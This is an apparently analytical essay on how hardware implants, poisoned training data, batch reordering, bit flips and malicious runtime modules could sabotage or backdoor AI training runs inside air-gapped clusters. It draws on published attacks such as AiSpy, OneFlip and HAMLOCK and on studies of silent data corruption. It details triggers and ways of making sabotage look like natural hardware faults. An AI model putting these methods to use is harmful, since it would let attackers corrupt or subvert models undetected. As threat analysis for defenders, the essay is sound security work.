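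In one of the LS-DYNA attacks, the stress values that the program calculated were correct up to a density of 30 and then fell steadily, to 1% of their true value at 60. If the decline follows a straight line, the fraction of the true value at density ρ is

1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

At a density of 33, this is about 0.90, an error of 10%. That is much easier to overlook than an error of 99%, but when Symantec tested the malware at around this density, the simulated material still compressed more than it should have.

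Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) describes two linked parts of the malware, one that tracked the simulation's progress and one that altered its numbers. Both had to reach the right stage before the tampering began. According to Symantec, the malware altered results only in full-scale blast and detonation runs, so someone who checked the software on a small example would have seen correct results.

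fast16 also spread to other computers on the same network, though its makers built it not to go beyond that network. SentinelLABS points out that a scientist could have exposed the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a separate system. If the malware had already spread to the second computer, both would have given the same wrong answer. In a training cluster, an implant in every server of one model could defeat a comparison between servers in the same way.

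No public evidence shows whether fast16 delayed anyone's work. Reversemode thinks it probably succeeded but offers no record of its effects. Symantec says it is unknown how users reacted, and notes that an expert might have noticed that the altered values didn't fit the rest of the model. The published analyses establish that someone built a tool to corrupt a specific kind of calculation without needing to send the results anywhere, and that it stayed out of public view for about 20 years. They don't establish that the target networks were air-gapped.

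### What an isolated attacker loses

Symantec found that fast16 had separate rules for up to ten builds of the simulation software. The density threshold stayed at 30 because it depended on the physics of uranium, but the attackers had to adapt the code that connected the malware to each new build. They seem to have kept up with their targets' software updates for years.

An implant fixed before delivery would not get that help. Researchers change training code often, to fix faults, try new methods or use the hardware better. Even a small change can alter where the gradients sit in memory or the order in which a network card receives them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each change has a 5% chance of breaking a payload that depends on such details. After 24 changes, the chance that it still works is

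0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

A cruder payload would remain usable for longer. An implant that disabled a server after several weeks of heavy work would depend on almost no details of the training software. The more precisely an attacker wants to affect the model, the more the payload depends on code that may not exist when the hardware ships.

Espionage could supply some of this knowledge in advance. *W32.Duqu* (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere) describes malware nearly identical to Stuxnet that was built for spying, and calls it the precursor to a future attack of the same kind. The air gap hinders spying too, because an implant that cannot send out the weights would also struggle to send out a description of the training software. The attacker would have to learn about that software from people, from computers outside the gap, or from public software such as PyTorch that the operator also uses.

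Timing also becomes harder to control. The simplest solution is a built-in date. Symantec found that the early version of Stuxnet had one, 4 July 2009, after which it stopped spreading. But a date chosen at the factory could fall between training runs, or after the operator had replaced the hardware. An implant could instead wait for a long period of heavy load, so that its timing followed the operator's schedule. However, operators often stress-test new servers before using them, so a payload that reacted too quickly would activate during testing and might lead someone to examine the machine.

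An attacker who has no way to contact an implant cannot cancel the attack. Langner notes that Stuxnet's makers had no technical means of removing it from infected controllers. A state might install an implant during a crisis, and it might then damage a rival's cluster two years later, in the middle of negotiations. An expiry date would reduce this danger but would also shorten the implant's useful life.

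Finally, without an outgoing connection, attackers lose the implant's confirmation that the sabotage worked. Symantec noticed that one group of fast16's rules covered an older version of the targeted software but came after a group for a newer version. One explanation is that users saw strange results and went back to the older version, and the attackers then added rules for it. Symantec treats this as anecdotal evidence. If that explanation is right, someone was telling the attackers what was happening inside.

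The makers of an implant in a sealed cluster might learn only that a model came out late or performed badly. Hardware failures, weak data and poor research decisions can all produce the same result, so the makers would not know whether to try again. A government could not safely make plans that assume its rival was delayed.

### Triggers that can still come in

An attacker may still be able to send instructions to an isolated training cluster, because the cluster needs regular deliveries. Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to hardware components, since both can carry attacks from earlier in the supply chain. They also warn that coordinating attacks through software and training data could increase the damage. One possible form of coordination is an implant that stays dormant until a signal arrives in a delivery.

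Training data is the easiest way for an outsider to send a signal to an implant. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later helped users get around the model's safety rules. That text had to change the model's behaviour, whereas a signal to an implant would only have to be recognisable and could be harmless to the model.

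Such a signal could be very short. Take a data set of 30 terabytes, which has about 3 × 10¹³ positions where an 8-byte string could start. If the data were random, the chance that a chosen string appeared somewhere by accident would be about

3 × 10¹³ ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

or 1 in 600,000. Real text is far from random, so the attacker would have to choose a string that people don't otherwise write. The screening in the SL5 draft looks for content that could poison or manipulate a model, and an odd serial number in a forum post would give the reviewers little reason for suspicion.

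Getting the signal to the implant is harder. The operator might discard the page as low quality or remove it as a duplicate. An implant in a network card between storage and the accelerators might receive only token numbers, so its designer would have to know how the operator's software assigns them to text. A drive controller that handled the original files would be more likely to detect the signal, unless the server encrypted the data before storing it. Most BMCs would never receive the training data.

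Software and firmware updates could carry a signal with fewer of these problems, because they must arrive unchanged for their signatures to be valid. An implant could react to a version number or an apparently meaningless constant in a file. The update would not need to contain malicious code, so a reviewer who read every line might still approve it. A replacement part could also carry new instructions or a new payload, which it could pass to older implants over the server's internal connections.

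An attacker could also design an implant to activate only when several conditions are met. Banerjee and Aarne describe model backdoors that respond only when two triggers appear together, so that they stay dormant during the developer's tests. An implant could similarly require both a signal in the data and a month of continuous load. Accidental activation would be less likely, but the attack would fail if either condition never occurred.

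No public case shows an attacker activating an implant in an AI cluster by any of these routes. If one did work, the attacker could choose when to act and perhaps send a revised payload, but would still receive nothing back from the implant.

### How far the argument goes

The three premises support a limited conclusion. An implant's expected value to a saboteur is roughly

p × D

where p is the chance that it works as intended and D is the value of the damage. Isolation leaves D much as it was but lowers p, often by a large factor for precise attacks and by less for crude ones. For theft of the full weights through a covert channel, the chance of success falls close to zero. Sabotage therefore becomes more attractive relative to theft, although isolation gives an implant no ability to sabotage that it didn't already have.

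A state could accept a low chance of success for each implant and plant more of them. Langner makes a similar point about industrial targets, where attackers can give up some reliability in return for hitting many sites. Ten independent implants, each with a 30% chance of working, would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. But copies of the same payload are not independent, because one change to the training software could disable them all. The attacker would need different payloads in different components, which would cost more and give inspectors more to find.

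The operator can lower the odds further by keeping software versions and training schedules secret and by changing the details a payload would have to predict. Iran's changes to its centrifuge layout would have disabled the pressure attack even if nobody at Natanz knew about it.

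## Degrading a training run without being noticed

An implant can harm a training run by crashing it, slowing it down or making it compute wrong numbers. Crashes and slowdowns delay the model and raise its cost, but they don't corrupt its weights. Wrong numbers can make the model worse, and the operator may not find out until after paying for the whole run. Large clusters have so many accidental faults of all three kinds that sabotage could pass for one.

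### Crashes

A crash is easy to see because the job stops, and operators can often tell from the logs which server failed. Every accelerator loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time needed to restart.

Crashes were common in Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), the run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs over 54 days, and Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That is about 466 failures over the run.

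One extra crash a day would raise the number of interruptions by only about 12%. If each one wasted an hour, the run would lose about 4% of its time. Operators tend to remove a server that fails repeatedly, so a careful attacker would spread the crashes across servers. With eight GPUs per server, the run would have had 2,048 servers, so each of the 54 extra crashes could come from a different one.

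### Slowdowns

A slow accelerator produces no error message, but it can delay the whole cluster. The all-reduce cannot finish until every accelerator has contributed its gradient, so each step takes as long as the slowest accelerator needs. If one accelerator made every step 10% longer, a 54-day run would take more than 59 days.

Natural slowdowns are also common. *Holmes*, which draws on measurements from tens of thousands of GPUs, reports that some training steps take more than twice the normal time, and that these steps lengthen training more than failures do. *GUARD* reports that existing health checks mostly test whether hardware works correctly, so they often miss hardware that works but is slow.

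An operator who times each card can find one that is always slow. Rare delays across all the cards would be harder to trace. Suppose that an implant in each of 16,384 cards delayed one step in 10,000, chosen at random. The share of steps with at least one delay would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁶³⁸⁴ ≈ 0.81

Four steps in five would be slow, even though each card behaved normally 99.99% of the time. The operator would see that the cluster was slow but would have no obvious card to replace.

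### Silent data corruption in working clusters

Silent data corruption is the accidental equivalent of an implant that falsifies arithmetic. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to it during 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures exclude any corruption that nobody noticed.

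*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance and its university partners, reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a run the size of Meta's would have about 11 incidents, or one every five days. Most of the 18 did not set off the training software's alarms, which look for things like infinite values. All came from lasting defects that showed only occasionally. When the researchers repeated a small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. An implant that acted rarely could look much like one of these defects.

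*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs. The usual synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. A quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. A GPU that starts producing wrong results months after installation is therefore not suspicious in itself.

Engineers often blame the software first. In one case at ByteDance, the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, spiked during training. Engineers restarted from the same checkpoint several times. The loss spiked again at different steps in some runs and was normal in others, which eventually pointed to hardware. Zheng and colleagues say such searches can take weeks.

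They also estimated what a defective GPU costs, as a share of the computing needed for the full training run:

| Average steps before the fault shows | Repeating lost training | Finding the faulty GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 290% |

With the rarest faults, the search uses almost three times as much computing as the training run. A saboteur could therefore cause more delay by making the operator search for a fault than through the fault itself. These estimates assume the older industry method of rerunning jobs. ByteDance's newer system, which replays the exact work that went wrong, confirmed faulty GPUs within an hour in production. But it could miss an implant that stops after a few errors, because replay relies on the fault still being there, as a natural defect in a chip would be.

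### What wrong numbers do to a model

Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption, and trained identical models on healthy servers. The worst gradient error was 5.1% of the true gradient's size. During initial training, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, although the weights gradually drifted apart.

This drift was mostly harmless. When the team fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further for a particular task), most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on healthy hardware. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one server the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored zero on a reading test. A saboteur who only changed the weights slightly would probably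 get a different model of similar quality.

More frequent errors do more damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits during a GPU's matrix calculations. For a model with 60 million parameters, the loss after 1,000 steps depended on how often they did so:

| Faults injected | Final loss |
|---|---|
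| Never | 4.30 |
| Once in 1,000 steps | 4.30 |
| Once in 100 steps | 4.33 |
| Once in 10 steps | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Altenbernd and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted up to five steps. The models finished with the loss that fault-free models had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so the faults wasted roughly a third of the training. The researchers chose fault rates far above natural ones as a stress test, but an implant would not be limited to natural rates.

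Researchers disagree somewhat about which calculations are most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that almost all the lasting harm came from errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found lasting harm from errors in the forward pass, which makes predictions. The worst forward errors affected the queries and keys, numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. These errors barely changed the loss when they happened but left some of the largest differences at the end. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time, far more than Altenbernd and colleagues, which may explain why their results differ.

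A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is computing correctly. But both teams worked with small models, and the harm from a given fault is hard to predict. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study on real faulty hardware, reports that the impact depends strongly on how stable the training run is, which an attacker who designed an implant years in advance could not know.

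### How averaging dilutes an error

Most of these experiments used a single GPU or server, so nothing diluted the errors. In a large cluster, averaging divides one worker's gradient error e by the number of workers. To shift the average gradient ḡ by 1% of its size across 16,384 workers, one worker would need an error of

|e| = 0.01 × 16,384 × |ḡ| ≈ 164 × |ḡ|

An error 164 times the size of the average gradient should be conspicuous. It would stand out somewhat less against the affected worker's gradient, which is noisier than the average and usually larger. But even if the gradients were pure noise, one worker's would typically be only √16,384 = 128 times the size of the average, so the error would still be larger. If all the workers' gradients were of similar size, the 5.1% error that Ma and colleagues measured would shift an average over 16,384 workers by roughly 0.0003%.

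The calculation assumes that each accelerator holds a full copy of the model. If 16 accelerators shared each copy, there would be 1,024 copies and the necessary error would fall to about 10 times the average gradient. An error of that size could go unnoticed in the noise, but one accelerator would then affect only its own part of the weights.

If the same altered firmware is in every card, there is no dilution. Suppose that it adds the same small error b to each gradient:

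[(g₁ + b) + (g₂ + b) + … + (g_N + b)] / N = ḡ + b

If every card introduces the same error, equal to 1% of the average gradient, the average shifts by 1%. If only a tenth of the cards had the firmware, each would need an error of 10% to cause the same shift. If all of them had it, no card would look unusual beside its neighbours.

The errors must also point in the same direction. Independent random errors largely cancel, so across 16,384 cards their average is about 128 times smaller than a typical single error. Even a consistent error may do nothing. Language-model training commonly uses an update rule called AdamW, whose main term is

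change in a weight = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. If firmware made every gradient 1% smaller, m and √v would both shrink by 1%, and the change to the weight would be almost the same. The attacker would have to favour some weights over others, which is difficult for firmware that handles only long runs of unlabelled numbers.

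### Accidental defences

Dilution does not help much against extremely large errors. Computers store these numbers with an exponent that sets their scale, so flipping one exponent bit can multiply a value enormously. In tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, the size of the whole gradient was normally about 2, but some faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Dividing 10¹⁹ by 16,384 still leaves about 6 × 10¹⁴.

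Most large training runs use gradient clipping to keep unusual batches from disrupting training, and it also limits these errors. If the gradient's size |g| exceeds a chosen limit τ, the software multiplies the whole gradient by

τ / |g|

Gradient clipping keeps the step from being larger than usual, but the step may still point in the wrong direction. If an error is 1,000 times as large as the true gradient, nearly all of the clipped step comes from the error.

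An infinite value makes the clipping multiplier zero, so the software discards the entire batch and updates the weights using only past gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that in a large cluster one faulty device could waste the work of thousands of others for that step, though they tested only one GPU. An operator who records the gradient's size would see this immediately. Clipping doesn't stop a small, steady error, because the gradient stays below the limit.

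Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each piece of data. The most common type can repair one wrong bit and detect two, but three or more may go undetected. It also doesn't check the processor's arithmetic, and Zheng and colleagues found that it missed the faults in their defective GPUs. If an implant wrote false values through the memory controller, the controller would compute matching check bits for them, just as a network card would compute matching checksums.

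Restarting from a checkpoint undoes damage only if the checkpoint is older than the damage. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps corrupts at least ten checkpoints before anyone notices it. The restarted run would also still be exposed to the implant, unless the operator happened to leave out the affected machine.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks show how much a few wrong bits can harm a finished model. In these attacks, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first such attack on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory. It flipped bits in models' weights on an RTX A6000 and reduced the models' accuracy by up to 80%.

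*GPUThor* (2026) reports that GDDRHammer produced 34 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. According to Schneier, GeForge caused 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the RTX 6000, and its developers said that it and GDDRHammer could both take over a machine with the RTX 6000. A fourth attack, GPUBreach, also changes the tables that control access to memory. The IOMMU blocks GDDRHammer and GeForge when it is on, but GPUBreach appears to be the attack Schneier describes as working on the RTX A6000 even then.

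None of these attacks is an implant or targets the high-bandwidth memory of large training accelerators. *GPUThor* reports that error correction was enough to stop all four earlier attacks, but presents a stronger technique for attacking GPUs with that protection. An implant that could write to memory would not need to disturb the chips. Later training steps, however, could repair some of the damage.

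### Sabotage near the end of training

The closest published test of deliberate, subtle sabotage used software. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built AiSpy, a malicious module for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs and trains AI models. A developer might install such a module to speed up training. AiSpy needs only an ordinary user's rights and could enter an air-gapped cluster in a software update.

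The module watches the size of the gradients. Once they have shrunk enough to suggest that training is almost complete, it adds random noise to them until the run ends. By then the steps are usually small, which leaves little chance for training to correct the damage. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on three types of image classifier and three sets of images, with three runs of each combination. The average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, was:

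| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| VGG-16 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The overall average was 1.4 points. The noise began between 53% and 87% of the way through training, so each run was normal until then. Rahaman and colleagues argue that a developer would blame poor settings or bad luck. This is plausible if the developer looks only at the final accuracy, especially for a very large model that is too expensive to train twice.

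The claim that the noise looks like normal variation is less convincing. The settings allowed the noise to reach 50 or 100 times the natural spread of the gradient values. Anyone who recorded the gradient's size after the module had acted would probably see a sudden jump, and gradient clipping would reduce the noise.

The researchers did not test this attack on language models or a large cluster. Independent noise on 16,384 cards would mostly cancel out, so implants would have to generate the same noise on every card. Firmware could do this without identifying what each number meant, but it would still have to detect which numbers were gradients and when training was nearly over.

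AiSpy can also strengthen backdoors or destroy a finished model. In tests, flipping the signs of 25 carefully chosen weights reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 89.0% to 0.5%. The same number of flips reduced a LLaMA language model's accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative from 95.2% to 52.1%, barely better than guessing. A developer would notice either failure at the first evaluation and could reload a clean checkpoint. A loss of one or two points is harder to notice, but a state might not think it worth the effort, because the developer could partly make up for it with more training.

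## Steering or backdooring a model from compromised hardware

A state that gains little from making a rival's model slightly worse might gain more from model subversion, which means making the model serve the state's aims while still working well. Subversion is harder than sabotage because very few changes to a model produce a chosen behaviour. An implant that misread its data might still do some harm if it was meant for sabotage, but in a subversion attempt the mistake would probably cause an ordinary fault, which could lead the operator to the implant.

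An implant could act on the training data, the order in which the model receives it, the gradients, the saved weights, or the finished model while it runs. Published experiments cover all five, but most used malicious software or small image classifiers. No known public experiment has used an implant in a training cluster to backdoor a large language model.

### Substituting training data

Data poisoning means putting malicious examples into a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Poisoning during fine-tuning followed the same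 pattern. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, so a larger data set would need more poisoned documents.

If each document had 1,000 tokens, the poison would come to 250,000 tokens, or about one in a million for the largest models. A single machine in a big training run handles far more text than that. Take a run of 15 trillion tokens in which one node, a server or group of servers with its own share of the data, processes a thousandth of the total:

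15 × 10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens

This is 60,000 times the 250,000 poisoned tokens. Even if 59,000 servers shared the run equally, each would process about 254 million tokens, or about 1,000 times the number of poisoned tokens. The averaging that dilutes one machine's false gradient would not protect the model, because the poisoned documents in the experiments were also a tiny part of the training data. The documents would be easy to store, since they would take up only 1 megabyte at about 4 bytes per token.

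One altered machine would therefore handle enough data, but this doesn't show that an implant could make the substitution. Souly and colleagues added finished documents to the data set before training, and the normal software processed them like any others. An implant would have to insert them into data that someone else's software had already prepared. Encrypted storage and the operator's own token numbering would hinder it, as they would an implant looking for a signal in the data. It would also probably have to make each replacement exactly as long as the original. A run of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times larger than the largest in the experiments, so the number of documents needed might not stay constant at that scale.

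An outsider can avoid most of these problems by publishing the documents on the web and waiting for the developer to collect them. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the text gets through the developer's filters. An implant would have the advantage of acting after filtering and human review. It might also reach the data for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to behave. Most of that data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider.

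Rahaman and colleagues, who built AiSpy, the malicious module for ONNX Runtime, ran the closest experiment to a substitution from inside the training system. They added question-and-answer pairs to the last stage of fine-tuning so that language models with up to 7 billion parameters would answer certain innocent-looking questions with code words. The code words revealed the developer's secret training settings, but the mechanism is the same as a backdoor's. The attack worked in all 19 combinations of model and data set. However, the added pairs made up 5% to 15% of the training data at that stage, a far larger share than in the experiments with 250 documents. The researchers first ran these tests with ordinary scripts and built the ONNX Runtime version afterwards.

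### Reordering batches

An attacker can also influence a model without changing any training example. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, started from the fact that each training step depends on the weights left by the step before. After N steps from starting weights w₁, the weights are approximately

w₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ gₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it.

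The attack trains a small stand-in model on the same data as the real one and uses the stand-in's errors to rank the examples. Both versions of the attack only make a model worse. Changing only the order of whole batches reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 91% to between 78% and 80%, but had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles. Moving individual examples between batches did much more damage to both, and reduced the news classifier's accuracy from 91% to as little as 57%.

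Shumailov and colleagues created a backdoor by choosing which examples went into a batch, repeating some and leaving others out. They computed the gradient that images with a trigger would produce, then searched for normal images that together produced a similar gradient. The trigger never appeared in the training images, but the weights changed almost as if it had. Most models learned the trigger within three to five of these batches.

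The table shows how often a trained model put images with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. Chance would give about 10%.

| | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger placed in the training images | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Chosen normal images, attacker can read the model | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Chosen normal images, attacker cannot read the model | 56% | 49% | 68% |

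The figures for chosen images varied widely by target class, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points. They also depended on a large, flag-like trigger. With a pattern of nine white lines instead, the success rate never exceeded 34%.

Shumailov and colleagues say an attacker could put this code in the disk, the operating system, or the software that distributes stored data. A disk's controller could change which examples arrive, but it is far too weak to train a second model and compare the gradients of 300 candidate batches, as the researchers did. A DPU might manage this for a small classifier. For a leading language model, the second model would need much more computing power, and each batch might contain millions of tokens instead of 128 images. The attack also uses the first pass through the data to collect examples, but developers often train language models on most of their text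 only once.

### Altering gradients

An implant that altered gradients directly would need to know which direction led to the backdoor. Computing that direction takes a lot of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, so one 1,000-token document in a trillion-parameter model takes

6 × 10¹² × 1,000 = 6 × 10¹⁵ operations

A control processor running a billion operations per second would need about 69 days to compute a gradient for a trillion-parameter model, and by then the weights would have changed. The gradient would also fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits per number. Firmware can't compute it alone, so an attacker would have to get the accelerators to do it.

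AiSpy shows how. An accomplice outside the cluster contributes a poisoned image to a public data set. The image contains the trigger and also a faint pattern that looks like noise. The accomplice and the module agree on the pattern beforehand. For each image x and pattern c, the module computes

score = (x · c) ÷ (c · c)

The score is near zero for normal images and near a known value for the marked one. When AiSpy finds the marked image, it removes the faint pattern so that the model learns only the trigger. It then inserts the image into the next 200 batches and multiplies the resulting gradient by five. The accelerators compute the gradient as usual, so the module only has to enlarge it. Rahaman and colleagues limited the factor to five to keep the gradient within its normal range.

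They say this raises a single image's share of the training from 0.02% to 20%. (One image out of CIFAR-10's 50,000 is actually 0.002%, so the same settings would give 2%.) They tested two kinds of trigger, a white square and a subtle warping of the whole image, with one poisoned image in each data set:

| Data set | White square, without AiSpy | White square, with AiSpy | Warping, without AiSpy | Warping, with AiSpy |
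|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

These are the backdoor's success rates, averaged over three runs. The paper's introduction claims more than 97% on all three data sets, but the detailed results support that only for CIFAR-10. The rates are still striking, because one image had almost no effect without the module.

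AiSpy is software, and ONNX Runtime gives it access to inputs, labels and gradients by name. A network card would have a harder task, because a gradient already combines many examples by the time it leaves an accelerator, and the card could not enlarge the contribution of just one. The faint pattern is also suited to images, whose brightness values can be changed slightly. Tokens are discrete, so for a language model the accomplice would need another kind of mark, such as a rare string of text.

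### Replacing or editing the weights

An attacker who controls the checkpoint store could train a poisoned model elsewhere and substitute its weights for the real ones, a "model swap" that Banerjee and Aarne worry about. This takes little computing power inside the cluster but a great deal outside it. The attacker would also need to start from a nearly identical model, because an unrelated one would behave differently at the first test. An air gap that keeps the current weights secret therefore makes a convincing swap difficult, unless the operator started from a public model.

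A small edit to the existing weights is easier to deliver. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, present OneFlip, an attack that creates a backdoor in an image classifier by changing a single bit. A computer stores a 32-bit weight as

v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A weight of 0.75 has an exponent field of 126 and a fraction of 0.5. Flipping the last bit of the exponent changes it to 127 and the weight to 1.5.

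OneFlip chooses a weight to alter in the model's last layer, where it connects a neuron to the attacker's chosen class. It then searches for a trigger that strongly activates that neuron. In one example, the neuron's output is normally 0.1, so the altered weight adds only 0.15 to the score for the chosen class. With the trigger, the output is 10 and the weight adds 15, which is enough to decide the answer. Averaged over four image datasets, the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time and reduced accuracy on normal images by 0.06%.

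The attacker does the search beforehand on another computer, so the attack needs almost no computing power on the victim's machine. But the attacker must know the model's structure and every weight. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker can run a program on the same machine and flip the bit with Rowhammer.

Rowhammer makes the attack less dependable. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), which reports the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware, found that earlier proposals were too optimistic about which bits an attacker could flip. *ROBBIN* (2026) similarly argues that the results of newer attacks, including OneFlip, usually reflect one favourable outcome on one device, and that unintended flips in neighbouring bits can ruin the model. An implant that could write to memory directly would avoid this problem, but the attacker would still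 need to know which bit to change.

That knowledge is easier to get when a developer fine-tunes a public model. *WBP* describes an attack that flips bits in the weights during fine-tuning. The attacker chooses the bits by studying the public version and does not need to know what task the victim is training it for. Bringing a public model into an air-gapped cluster would give an attacker the same opportunity, while training a model from random starting weights would not.

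### Are edited weights easy to detect?

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights below data poisoning because they think such changes are relatively easy to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise, which causes a sharp rise in loss that developers would see when comparing checkpoints.

OneFlip is a counterexample to this reasoning. It leaves no zeros, and a 0.06% drop in accuracy would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The changed weight goes from 0.75 to 1.5, and both are unremarkable values. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the approach to quantized models, whose weights are low-precision whole numbers, so the problem isn't limited to 32-bit formats.

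Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage. A checksum would reveal even a single bit changed after the developer computed it. It would not help if an implant had changed a weight in an accelerator's memory during training, because the developer would sign the altered version.

Their ranking is probably still right for an air-gapped cluster, but for a different reason. A subtle edit requires the attacker to know the weights, which the air gap is meant to keep secret, while someone who poisons the training data can write the documents years before the weights exist. Data poisoning techniques are also improving. Banerjee and Aarne cite work on post-training data in which another language model failed to remove the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

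### Changing the results while a model runs

An implant in an accelerator could change what the chip computes from a model's weights while leaving the weights mostly unchanged. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The attack slightly alters one to three of the model's neurons so that a 3-by-3-pixel trigger square produces unusually high values in them. On its own, the altered model still classified images with the trigger correctly.

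The rest of the backdoor consists of two small circuits in the chip. The first reads the sign or exponent of the chosen neurons' values and activates the second when these cross a threshold. The second then adds a large amount to the score for the attacker's class. The circuits do very little arithmetic because the model already detects the trigger.

With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded every time on four sets of images. With three neurons in different layers, it succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Without the altered chip, the models put at most 0.6% of triggered images into the attacker's class. Accuracy on normal images fell by up to 2.8 percentage points, which a careful developer might notice. The circuits increased the chip's area by no more than 0.1% and its power use usually by less than 0.05%, though the power increase reached 3.4% in one compact design. These figures come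 from chip design software, not measurements of a manufactured chip.

HAMLOCK is a narrow precedent for attacks on a training cluster. Amgain and colleagues studied small classifiers on custom chips for devices such as cars and sensors, and explicitly excluded GPUs. Their attacker can read and change both the model and the chip. The backdoor also works only while the model runs on the altered chip, so it would do nothing if a developer trained a model on compromised accelerators and then ran it on clean ones. The danger would be greater if the developer used the same type of chip for both, or ran the finished model inside the air-gapped cluster.

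Swarup Bhunia, who worked on both HAMLOCK and AiSpy, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that he expects the method of detecting a trigger to carry over to language models on custom chips. His team is working on this but has not yet published evidence. Eclypsium's tampering from a DPU affected a running language model by changing its weights in memory, which did not require an altered chip.

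### Bytes without meaning

All these attacks require some knowledge of what the data represents. The 32 bits that represent a weight of 0.75 also represent the whole number 1,061,158,912, and nothing in the bits shows which is intended. Training software keeps track of this, but a network card or drive controller normally receives only the bytes and an address to send them to.

The HAMLOCK attack works only if the altered circuits compute the chosen neurons. In a custom chip built for one model, the designer knows which circuit computes each neuron and can put the altered circuits in the right place. In a general-purpose accelerator, the same circuit handles different neurons from one moment to the next. Amgain and colleagues say their attack would then need control of the vendor's software to send the chosen neurons to the altered circuits. An attacker who only changed the chip would not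 have that control.

Like other precise payloads, the attack could miss its target if the training software later changed, for example by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Encrypting the data on the server would hide it from a drive or network card.

Unencrypted checkpoints are easier to interpret than gradients on a network, because the files normally list the name, number format and position of each block of weights. The training software needs this list to load the weights, and a DPU between the server and its storage could read it too. But an attacker who knows which block belongs to the last layer still has to work out which weight to change to create a useful backdoor. OneFlip finds that weight by analysing the model, which could take a lot of computing power if the model is very large.

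A more practical design might use the hardware only to deliver malicious software. A BMC or DPU that could alter the server's operating system might install a module like AiSpy, which would get its information from the training software by name and so mostly avoid having to interpret raw bytes. The implant would be less secret, because the module would run on the main server, where the operator could look for it. The attacker would still have to predict which training software the operator used, although many developers use public frameworks such as PyTorch. Rahaman and colleagues note that PyTorch gives an extension narrower access than ONNX Runtime does.

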